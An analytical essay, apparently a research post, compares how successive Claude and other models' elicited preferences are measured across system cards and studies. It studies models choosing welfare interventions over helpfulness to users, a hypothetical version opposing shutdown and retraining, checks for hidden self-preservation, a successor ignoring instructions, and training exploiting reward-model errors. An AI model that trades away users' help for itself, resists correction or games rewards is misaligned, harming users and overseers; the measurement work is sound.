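The Opus 4.8 card used a redesigned set of trade-offs, with 50 baseline scenarios at five levels of importance. Each trade had an *instance-level* version, which affects only the current conversation, and a *policy-level* version, which affects all instances of Claude. Because the design changed, the new rates can't be used to continue the series from April's 83% and 80%.

The table lists the comparisons that can be made from the text of the cards. It includes no intervals because the text gives none for these rates. Each row uses a single design, but in the second, third and fourth rows, one side of the comparison comes from the Opus 4.8 card and the other from the Mythos 5 card.

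| Welfare intervention chosen over | Earlier model | Later model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor helpfulness | Opus 4.6: 80% | Mythos Preview: 83% | +3 |
| Greatest helpfulness, instance level | Opus 4.8: 24% | Mythos 5: 9% | −15 |
| Greatest helpfulness, policy level | Opus 4.8: 68% | Mythos 5: 24% | −44 |
| Avoiding a ruined day for one person, instance level | Opus 4.8: under 10% | Mythos 5: 4% | A fall of less than 6 |
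| Helpfulness, all levels, new prompt | Other models: 14% to 39% | Opus 5: 41% | +2 to +27 |

Doubling consistency would produce the fall from 24% to 9%, because it would double the log-odds from −1.15 to −2.31. For a single trade, however, the same doubling would raise 68% to 82%, and no change in consistency could take it below 50%, so consistency alone could not produce the fall from 68% to 24%.

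These rates are averages over many trades, though, and an average can cross 50% without any change in preferences. Suppose a model slightly prefers three of five interventions to the baseline (by 0.5) and strongly rejects the other two (by 3). It chooses the interventions in 39% of trades. If it becomes four times as consistent, that rises to 53%.

If the trades were the same, a uniform difference in consistency can't explain why Mythos 5 chose the intervention 24% of the time on average and Opus 4.8 chose it 68% of the time. Steadier choices could at most double Mythos 5's rate, to 48%, because the model already chooses the intervention more than half the time in any trade where it favors it. Noisier choices could raise the rate to 62% at most, by turning trades in which the model never chose the intervention into 50/50 choices.

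The reported rate for the same model can also differ between cards. In one control experiment, researchers gave the intervention to another instance of Claude instead of the one making the choice. The Opus 4.8 card reports that Opus 4.8 chose the intervention in 44% of trades for itself and 46% for the other instance. The Mythos 5 card gives 34% and 36% for the same model. The gap between self and other is 2 points in both cards, but the rates differ by 10 points. An error of that size could account for much of the 15-point fall in the second row, but not the 44-point fall in the third.

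Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, published in July, broke the series again by changing the prompt. Under the old prompt, Opus 5 reasoned that it would refuse to harm users anyway, so it could choose the welfare intervention and still avoid the harm. Anthropic rewrote the prompt to rule this out and retested all the models with it. It warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Retesting the old models is the right remedy, because it makes the comparison within the new card valid.

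The main changes in method are as follows:

| Card | Tasks in tournament | Effect of task attributes | Trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3,600 | Correlation with a judge's ratings | Three levels |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,600 | Slopes from rewritten tasks | Five levels, two scopes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3,600 | Slopes | Several levels, two scopes |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,600 | Slopes | Several levels, two scopes |
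| Opus 5 | 3,640 | Slopes | Two scopes, new prompt, all models retested |

Anthropic described Opus 4.8's high rates as part of a trend of recent models choosing welfare interventions more often, but couldn't tell whether the cause was growing self-interest or more attention to wellbeing in training. Mythos 5 did not continue the trend, while Opus 5 chose the interventions slightly more often than any earlier model under the new prompt. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 chose them less often than most earlier models. The evidence supports real differences between models, but not a steady rise in self-interest.

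Reluctance to cause harm changed much less. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 rarely accepted more than brief annoyances to users in return for a welfare intervention. With the new prompt, all models were more reluctant, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted more than negligible harm.

### Why the models chose the interventions

A choice rate doesn't show how the model interpreted the choice. Claude models often argued that a welfare intervention would also help the user, for instance because learning about its mistakes would help the model give better advice. Under the new prompt, this reasoning appeared in 72% of Mythos 5's choices of an intervention and 68% of Opus 5's, but only 29% of Sonnet 5's. Equal choice rates for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 would therefore have different meanings.

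Researchers recalculated the rates without the responses that contained this reasoning. Opus 5's rate fell from 41% to 26%, while Sonnet 5's hardly changed. In the earlier card, excluding such responses lowered Mythos 5's rate on the item about having input into deployment from 74% to 7%, and on the item about knowing basic facts about itself from 67% to zero.

The filtered rates aren't a pure measure of self-interest either. A model may mention the user's benefit to justify a choice it would have made anyway, and filtering out those responses removes many choices of the intervention, whatever the reason for them. The gap between the raw and filtered rates is better read as a sign of how uncertain the interpretation is.

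### Preferences that depend on who asks

The rates also depended on who the model thought was asking. In the usual trade-off prompt, the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team. The researchers tried leaving out that attribution, and also tried adding a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The table shows how often each model chose the intervention over minor helpfulness.

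| Model | No mention of the team | Welfare team | Note about training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 45% | 57% |
| Opus 4.6 | 47% | 80% | 90% |
| Mythos Preview | 59% | 83% | 91% |

(One passage of the card has Mythos Preview's last two figures the other way round. The order here matches the card's main result and the pattern in the other models.)

Mentioning the team raised Opus 4.6's rate by 33 points, far more than the 3-point difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview under the same prompt. Anthropic notes that the models stayed in the same order under every framing, and in the Opus 4.8 card it recommends comparing models rather than relying on absolute rates. Comparing models helps only partly, because the gap between them also changed with the framing. Mythos Preview was 12 points above Opus 4.6 when the prompt didn't mention the team, 3 points above when it did, and 1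 point above with the note about training. The gap also shrinks in log-odds, from 0.48 to 0.20 to 0.12, so the ceiling at 100% doesn't fully explain the change.

The order of a model's priorities can also change with the prompt. With the usual prompt, Opus 4.8 ranked input into training and into the deployment of its successors first and second among the interventions. When the prompt didn't mention Anthropic, they fell to ninth and twelfth. Opus 4.8 reasoned that without Anthropic's involvement, its views might carry no weight. If that explains the drop, the prompt changed its beliefs about the offer rather than its values. The ability to end conversations, continued deployment and better memory ranked low under both prompts, which is some evidence that it wasn't hiding a wish for self-preservation from Anthropic.

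The models' choices also depended on who would benefit. When the intervention went to another instance, Mythos 5's overall rate rose from 19% to 27%, and it was 3.5 times as willing to grant the ability to end an abusive conversation. It reasoned that it was unlikely to need this option itself but was less sure about the other instance. Opus 4.8's overall rate barely changed because opposite shifts offset each other. It chose protections more often for the other instance, and information, such as whether its advice had helped, more often for itself.

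### Comparing the task rankings directly

Correlations between task scores and attributes such as difficulty can miss changes in preferences that the attributes don't capture. If two models' scores each correlate at 0.5 with difficulty, the correlation between the two sets of scores can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A rank correlation between the two models' scores covers every task and doesn't depend on a judge's ratings.

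Anthropic reports that Opus 5's task ranking had a "rank agreement" of 0.88 with that of Mythos 5 and 0.78 with that of Opus 4.8. Opus 5 thus ranked tasks more like a model from another line than like its own predecessor, which fits the results for generativity and agency. Its ranking of welfare interventions was close to those of both models, with agreement of 0.93 with Mythos 5 and 0.94 with Opus 4.8, even though Opus 5 was more willing overall to choose the interventions.

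The card's text doesn't specify which rank correlation it reports. If it is Kendall's tau, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 order 11% of task pairs differently, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 order 6% differently. If it is Spearman's rho and the scores are roughly normal, those shares are about 21% and 15%.

Harmful tasks probably raise both figures, because all the models reject them. Of the 50 tasks that Opus 5 avoided most, at least 80% were in the bottom tenth for each of the other models. Recomputing the agreement without harmful tasks would better show whether the models differ on ordinary work.

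A baseline from within a single version helps in interpreting these figures too. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the task scores from the standard prompt with scores from other wordings, such as asking which task seemed most enjoyable. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.89, except for the wording about which task was most helpful, where the correlation was 0.48. The 0.88 between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is therefore near the top of the range for one model under different wordings, and 0.78 is also within that range. Both comparisons between models used the same prompt, so wording doesn't explain why one figure is higher than the other. Repeating the tournament on Opus 5 with an unchanged prompt would show how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

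## Value changes that invariant statistics miss

Claude Opus 5 ranked welfare interventions almost exactly as earlier models did but chose them more often. Rank correlations miss that difference, as does any other statistic that stays the same when utilities are shifted and rescaled. This is a defect only if the shift and scale of utilities carry information about values.

### The argument that nothing is lost

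For an agent that maximizes expected utility, they carry none. Suppose an option leads to outcome i with probability p_i. If a·u + b replaces every utility u, the option's expected utility becomes

Σ p_i·(a·u_i + b) = a·Σ p_i·u_i + b

because the probabilities add up to 1. The same conversion applies to every option, so the best one stays the best. Two versions with the same beliefs, whose utilities differ only by shift and scale, would therefore make the same choice in every possible decision. The n − 2 difference ratios determine the utilities up to shift and scale, so they contain everything that could affect a choice. On this view, a claim that the new version cares twice as much about everything has no content.

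The argument works only if the agent always picks the best option, the list includes every outcome its decisions could bring about, and the fitted utilities are the ones that guide its behavior. Language models choose inconsistently, researchers' lists are short, and it is uncertain how forced choices relate to other behavior. Any one of these gaps can let a real change in values go unnoticed.

### Losing the zero point

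Suppose a list contains three things that could happen to a model, but not "no change". The table gives each outcome's utility relative to "no change".

| Outcome | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | −2 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Given a longer memory | 1 | −1 |

The old version is indifferent between being shut down and no change. The new version would choose no change over being shut down 88% of the time, and it also opposes the other two changes. But the distances between the three outcomes' scores are the same in both versions, so a fit that sets the average score to zero gives −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for both. Every ratio and correlation computed from these scores therefore shows perfect stability.

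Adding "no change" to the list, as Trhlik and colleagues did, fixes this. In the example, the distance from "no change" to shutdown, divided by the distance from shutdown to a longer memory, would go from 0 to −2.

This zero is only relative, since a model might dislike its present situation and so prefer shutdown to no change. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., Center for AI Safety, 2026) looked for a point that separates good experiences from bad ones. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the researchers showed models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They fitted utilities to the answers, then estimated the zero point.

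On the resulting scale, coding scored +0.70 and a user's attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules scored −1.63. The gap of 2.33 doesn't depend on the zero point, but the signs do. Legal tasks, at +0.13, and nonsensical input, at −0.04, could change sign if the estimated zero point were slightly off.

The Center for AI Safety also publishes an index of the share of conversations that are not confidently negative for a model. Rescaling the utilities wouldn't change which conversations are negative, but moving the zero point would, so the index keeps information about the zero point that a correlation discards. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones from the same family. Some of that difference could come from noise, because a model with erratic preferences may have few conversations that count as *confidently* negative.

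*AI Wellbeing* reports that models tried to end bad experiences when they had the chance, which gives some independent support for the estimated zero. Williams objects that the comparisons don't distinguish pleasure from a preference, a value judgment or role-play. Models also rated their happiness directly on a seven-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.47 with the fitted utilities. A new version's zero point could move just because it interprets the question about happiness differently.

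### A stricter reviewer with a similar ranking

Peer review gives an example of a change in an absolute standard. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. Each model rated papers from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or a 4 as acceptance. The table compares Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, on papers that both reviewed.

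| Sample | Papers | Accepted by Opus 4.6 | Accepted by Opus 5.5 | Changed to rejection | Changed to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 22 | 82% | 14% | 15 | 0 |
| Second | 57 | 58% | 14% | 25 | 0 |
| Random | 183 | 62% | 10% | 95 | 0 |

Chance doesn't explain the difference, since repeating the main test changed each version's verdict on only one paper. About 30% of human reviewers' ratings in the first two samples favored acceptance, so one version was much more lenient than the reviewers and the other was stricter.

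Guo also asked the models to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions. On the 57 papers in the second sample, the two versions' percentiles had a rank correlation of 0.73. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5, so the two versions would correlate at about 0.90 if they differed only by noise. This figure is approximate because those runs used the smaller main sample. The versions ranked the papers similarly, but with more reordering than noise would produce.

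An analyst who saw only the 0.73 would have reported a moderate change in which papers the model favored. They would not have known that the old version accepted four times as many papers as the new one, since the figure would have been the same if the new version had been more lenient.

Opus 5.5 placed papers lower than Opus 4.6 did, and its cut-off was higher. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, and Opus 5.5 to papers it placed above about the 52nd. When Guo asked for a percentile without a rating, the median was 65 for Opus 4.6 and 41 for Opus 5.5. Suppose Opus 4.6 puts three papers at 50, 60 and 70, and Opus 5.5 puts them 24 points lower, at 26, 36 and 46. Opus 4.6 accepts all three and Opus 5.5 accepts none, but the rank correlation between their percentiles is 1.

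The new version also wrote different reviews. Guo removed the scores from both versions' critiques and had each version rate them without seeing the papers. Replacing an Opus 4.6 critique with one from Opus 5.5 lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points on average. Even when rewritten in neutral language, the Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model checked a sample of these weaknesses against the papers and found support for more than 80% of them for both versions. So Opus 5.5 was stricter partly because it found more faults, not only because it judged the same faults more harshly.

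The acceptance rate can also miss changes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna made the same accept-or-reject decision on each of the 24 main papers, but their percentiles correlated at only 0.10. Some of that disagreement may be noise.

Telling the models that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions didn't bring their acceptance rates closer together. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%. Guo then used a separate cut-off for each version, accepting the top 30% of papers by that version's own percentiles. With ties broken at random, the two versions agreed on an average of 46.5 out of 56 papers, compared with 32 under their original ratings.

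This repairs the reviewing tool, but it makes the acceptance rates equal by construction, which hides the change in the tool's standard. It also didn't bring the verdicts measurably closer to those of human reviewers. To study the change, an analyst should report the acceptance rate next to the rank correlation. For utilities, the equivalent is to ask whether the model would accept each outcome in place of the status quo.

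### Losing choice consistency

Suppose an old version picks the better of two outcomes 70% of the time and the new version picks it 99% of the time. The gap between the outcomes' Bradley–Terry scores grows from 0.85 to 4.6. If all the other gaps grow by the same factor of 5.4, every difference ratio, exchange rate and correlation stays the same.

In 1,000 such decisions, the old version goes against its preference about 300 times and the new one about 10 times. If both versions prefer reporting an error to hiding it, the number of hidden errors falls from about 300 to about 10, and if they prefer hiding errors, the number of reported errors falls by the same amount.

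Whether this counts as a change in values depends partly on how values are defined. Helzner borrows a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi between being committed to a standard and living up to it. Under this distinction, the two versions have the same commitments, but the new one lives up to them better. A developer who has to predict what the model will do needs to know both what its commitments are and how well it lives up to them.

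The simplest remedy is to publish raw choice rates for a fixed set of questions, asked at the same temperature, although these rates mix consistency with strength of preference. They are easiest to interpret with only two options. With three options worth 1, 0.9 and 0, a model with no consistency picks the middle one 33% of the time. The rate is 41% at a consistency of α = 3 and 12% at α = 20. As consistency rises, the middle option first gains choices from the worst option and then loses them to the best, even though the model's preferences haven't changed.

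A related failure occurs when models give scores instead of making choices. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open-weight models that scored research proposals. They distinguish a shift in the average score, a change in the order of the proposals, and a loss of resolution, in which the scores no longer separate good proposals from bad ones. Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient. Mistral-Small 3.2 lost resolution and gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

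The Mistral model could still recognize flaws. Its lists of defects separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's lists did, so the problem was in converting that assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores.

A rank correlation did detect this failure, because identical scores have no order. Kendall's tau was 0.18 between the two Mistral versions and 0.61 between the two Qwen versions. With repeated forced choices, however, the rank correlation could stay close to 1 while individual decisions became almost random. A model that picks one outcome over another 52% of the time still ranks it higher, and with enough replies the fit will recover the whole order.

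Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls on a fixed set of items before relying on a new version. The analyst first checks whether the scores have lost their spread, then whether the items' ranking has changed more than it does between runs of one version, and finally whether the average has moved. The same sequence makes sense for utilities, because a shift in the zero point means little if the model has started to choose at random.

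### Strength against goals outside the list

A model also has goals that the list leaves out, such as following instructions. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and following an instruction is worth 3. If obeying a user's instruction leads to C and ignoring it leads to A, the model gains 3 by obeying but loses 2 by getting C instead of A. The net advantage of obeying is 1, so the model obeys 73% of the time.

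In one possible successor, the three outcomes matter twice as much as before and following instructions matters the same, so ignoring the instruction now outweighs following it. Another possible successor has the same values as the old version but is twice as consistent.

| Measure | Old version | Outcomes matter twice as much | Twice as consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of B between C and A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
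| Chooses A over C | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Obeys the instruction that leads to C | 73% | 27% | 88% |

No statistic computed from A, B and C, including the raw choice rates, distinguishes the two successors. The instruction distinguishes them because they respond to it in opposite directions, and greater consistency alone can't move a choice rate from one side of 50% to the other.

An analyst can therefore detect the change by including the outside goal in the comparisons. The gap between A and C, divided by the value of following the instruction, rises from 2/3 to 4/3, and the model's usual response reverses when this ratio passes 1. Anthropic's trade-offs between a model's welfare and its helpfulness to users have this form. The method covers only the goals the analyst thinks to include, and the model may give less weight to a described instruction than to a real one.

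### Equal rankings that train a model differently

The same trade-off between scale and an outside goal appears in the training of language models. Developers often use a *reward model*, which scores another model's answers, and train the second model to earn higher scores. The usual objective also includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − λ · (divergence from the starting model)

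Here λ sets the weight of the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best solution as halving λ. When two answers start out equally likely and λ is 1, the best solution gives the preferred answer 73% of the time if their rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2. The two sets of rewards have the same order and the same difference ratios, but they produce different models.

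Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found a further difference, in reward variance, after putting all rewards on a common scale. Reward variance measures how widely rewards differ among the answers that the model in training is likely to give. When those answers receive nearly equal rewards, training changes the model slowly. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

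The main experiment used one reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, was then trained with a copy of that reward model that put all answers in the same order but with smaller gaps between their scores. Other runs used reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. The copy's scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other models. True quality rose more slowly with the copy than with less accurate reward models.

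After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because gains from an inaccurate reward model level off sooner and can reverse as the model in training learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

Two reward models can rank answers identically, with a rank correlation of 1, but differ in the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. A difference ratio can show this. Suppose one reward model scores answers A, B and C at 1, 0 and −1, and another at 1, 0.9 and −1. The gap between A and B is half the full range for the first and a twentieth of it for the second. If the model in training gives A and B equally often and almost never gives C, its reward variance is a hundred times smaller with the second reward model. If it mostly gives B and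 C, its reward variance is larger with the second. Because reward variance affects training speed, which reward model trains faster depends on how often the model in training gives each answer, as well as on the rewards.

Sometimes the order of the scores is enough. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model that ranks answers perfectly is always optimal here, however small the gaps between its scores.

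These results apply directly to elicited utilities if a developer uses one version's scores as the reward for training another. Otherwise they are only a warning that equal rankings can have unequal effects. Elicited utilities summarize choices a model has already made, and the work of Razin and colleagues does not imply that a model with more widely spread utilities pursues them harder.

### Utilities that don't work as incentives

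Experiments are needed to test whether models pursue their measured preferences at all. In the June 2026 study *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven models did not reliably write better for outcomes they preferred, even though their fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. For this and the study's other contrasts, the table shows how often judges preferred the text from the first prompt, excluding ties.

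| First prompt | Second prompt | First text preferred | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a high-utility outcome | Promises a low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Promises a high-utility outcome | Promises care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |
| Urges the model to try hard | No such appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
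| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises nothing | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

(The first row covers 8,400 pairs of texts, and the other contrasts used separate texts.)

Preferred outcomes had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking the models to try hard worked in 25, so they were not already performing as well as they could. Larger utility gaps didn't help either, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

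The result for harmful outcomes shows that a promised consequence can affect the quality of a model's work. But the experimenters chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject, so the effect may come from a learned reluctance to assist with harm rather than from the fitted utilities. The first interval is also consistent with a small incentive effect, and the study did not include the most advanced models of the time.

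For comparisons between versions, the gap between utilities and behavior is more serious than a lost zero point or unit. Suppose a new version makes exactly the same forced choices as the old one but works harder for the outcomes it prefers. Its raw scores, choice rates and ratios would all match the old version's, so adding outcomes to the list or reporting consistency wouldn't reveal the change. The analyst would have to run the incentive test on both versions.

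Other kinds of behavior follow stated preferences more closely. Slama and colleagues, whom the study cites, found that models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with how they moved through a virtual environment and which conversation topics they chose. Stated preferences correlated reliably with behavior, but more strongly in some models and conditions than in others. Since the link between preferences and behavior differs between models, retraining could change it too, even if the preferences stay the same.
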